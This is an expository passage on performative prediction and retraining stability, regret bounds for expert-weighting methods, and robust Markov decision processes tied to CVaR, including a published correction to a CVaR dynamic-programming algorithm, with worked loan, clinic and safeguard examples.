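We can adapt their example of a biased coin to loans. Suppose that when the bank predicts a 50% default rate for everybody, 70% of one type of borrower and 30% of another default. Raising or lowering a prediction by one point moves the true rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction. A model trained on the first data predicts 70% for the riskier type, and 74% of them then default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it matches the default rate. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces.

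A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. Predicting 83.3% for the riskier type and 16.7% for the safer one reduces the squared loss from 0.1875 to 0.183. But only 76.7% of the riskier borrowers then default, so the model is no longer calibrated. Its loss is lower because the exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more certain. A bank that minimised this risk would cause some of its riskier customers to default.

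Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A treatment threshold can violate the last condition. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of relapse, and the clinic treats everyone above 10%. Treatment reduces the relapse rate to 5%, so a model retrained on the new records predicts 5%. The clinic stops treating these patients, the rate returns to 30%, and the cycle starts again. Including treatment as an input would fix this, because the model could then estimate the risk with and without treatment.

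Methods that look for stable points can converge to a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which they converge to the point with the highest possible performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes versions of retraining that use regularisation to avoid large jumps between models, or distributionally robust optimisation to protect under-represented groups.

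### Regret without a data distribution

Regret bounds don't require the data to come from any distribution. Suppose a clinic has ten forecasting models, known in this field as experts. In each round it follows one of them, then learns what loss each would have had. Losses lie between 0 and 1. A standard method chooses expert i with probability proportional to

e^(−η × total loss of expert i so far),

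so experts with high losses quickly lose influence. With N experts and T rounds, the method's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for the excess loss from starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second for the excess loss from reacting too strongly to recent losses. The η that minimizes the bound makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, so the average excess loss is at most about 0.011 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method but not its random choices. Adaptive conformal inference gives a similar guarantee for coverage.

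The comparison is only with the best single expert. If that expert has an average loss of 0.4, the method may have an average loss of 0.411, even if switching between experts at the right times would have given a loss of 0.1. The clinic must also find out every expert's loss. If it finds out only the loss of the expert it followed, a standard bound on the average excess loss rises to about 0.068.

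Regret is also harder to interpret when actions affect later data. An expert who always recommended preventive treatment might look wasteful on the patients who actually arrived, even though following his advice would have led to fewer relapses. DAgger instead computes regret from each policy's errors in the states that policy visits. If average regret is low, at least one policy in the sequence does nearly as well in its own states as the best fixed policy does on average over all the states collected.

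### Robust planning and CVaR

A policy can also fail because the transition probabilities in the Bellman equation are wrong. A robust Markov decision process specifies a set of possible probabilities, and its solution is the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. In the usual version, an adversary chooses from this set separately at every step, which keeps the calculation manageable but leads to very cautious policies. Suppose three safeguards fail independently with probability 0.1 each, and the loss is 1,000 if all three fail. The expected loss is 1. An adversary who can multiply each failure probability by 10 makes all three failures certain and raises the expected loss to 1,000.

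*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) limits the adversary over the whole sequence. The adversary can multiply the probability of each transition, but the product of the multipliers along any sequence of states can't exceed η. With η = 10, the probability of three failures can rise only from 0.001 to 0.01, so the worst expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The paper proves that this worst expected loss equals the CVaR of the total loss at level 1/η. In this example, that is the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes, which is (0.001 × 1,000) / 0.1 = 10. A policy that minimises CVaR is therefore also the best protection against errors of this kind in the transition probabilities.

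Dietterich illustrates the effect with rewards. Under one policy, the average total reward in the worst 10% of cases is 3.06. The policy that maximises this average raises it to 3.94 but makes the highest rewards less likely. By Chow and colleagues' theorem, an adversary with a budget of 10 could reduce the second policy's expected reward to 3.94 but no lower.

Finding such a policy is harder than ordinary planning because the best action may depend on the loss already accumulated, and a plan that minimises CVaR at the start may no longer do so halfway through. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), on route planning for planetary exploration, describes the alternative of recalculating CVaR at each stage. But this is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can do as much harm as possible at every step. In the example with three safeguards,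 this method gives a loss of 1,000 instead of 10.

Chow and colleagues proposed a faster algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state, and claimed that it found the best policies for all risk levels at once. Other researchers built on it, for example to plan the movements of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) then showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. They suspect that nobody noticed this earlier because it evaluates a fixed policy correctly.

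A small example shows the error. Half of a doctor's patients will have a loss of 1 whatever she does. For the others, she can choose treatment A, which always gives a loss of 3, or treatment B, which gives a loss of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Over the worst half of outcomes, the average loss is 3 with A and 2.5 with B. The algorithm gives 2.33, which no policy can achieve, because it lets the doctor choose between A and B after seeing how the adversary has divided the budget. A real policy has to work against every division.

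The error is in the algorithm and doesn't affect the link between CVaR and robustness. Methods that add the accumulated loss, rather than the risk level, to the state are still correct but usually need more computation. Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that no algorithm can always find a single policy that works for all risk levels, because in some problems different levels require conflicting actions. They recommend choosing the risk level first and training a separate policy for each.
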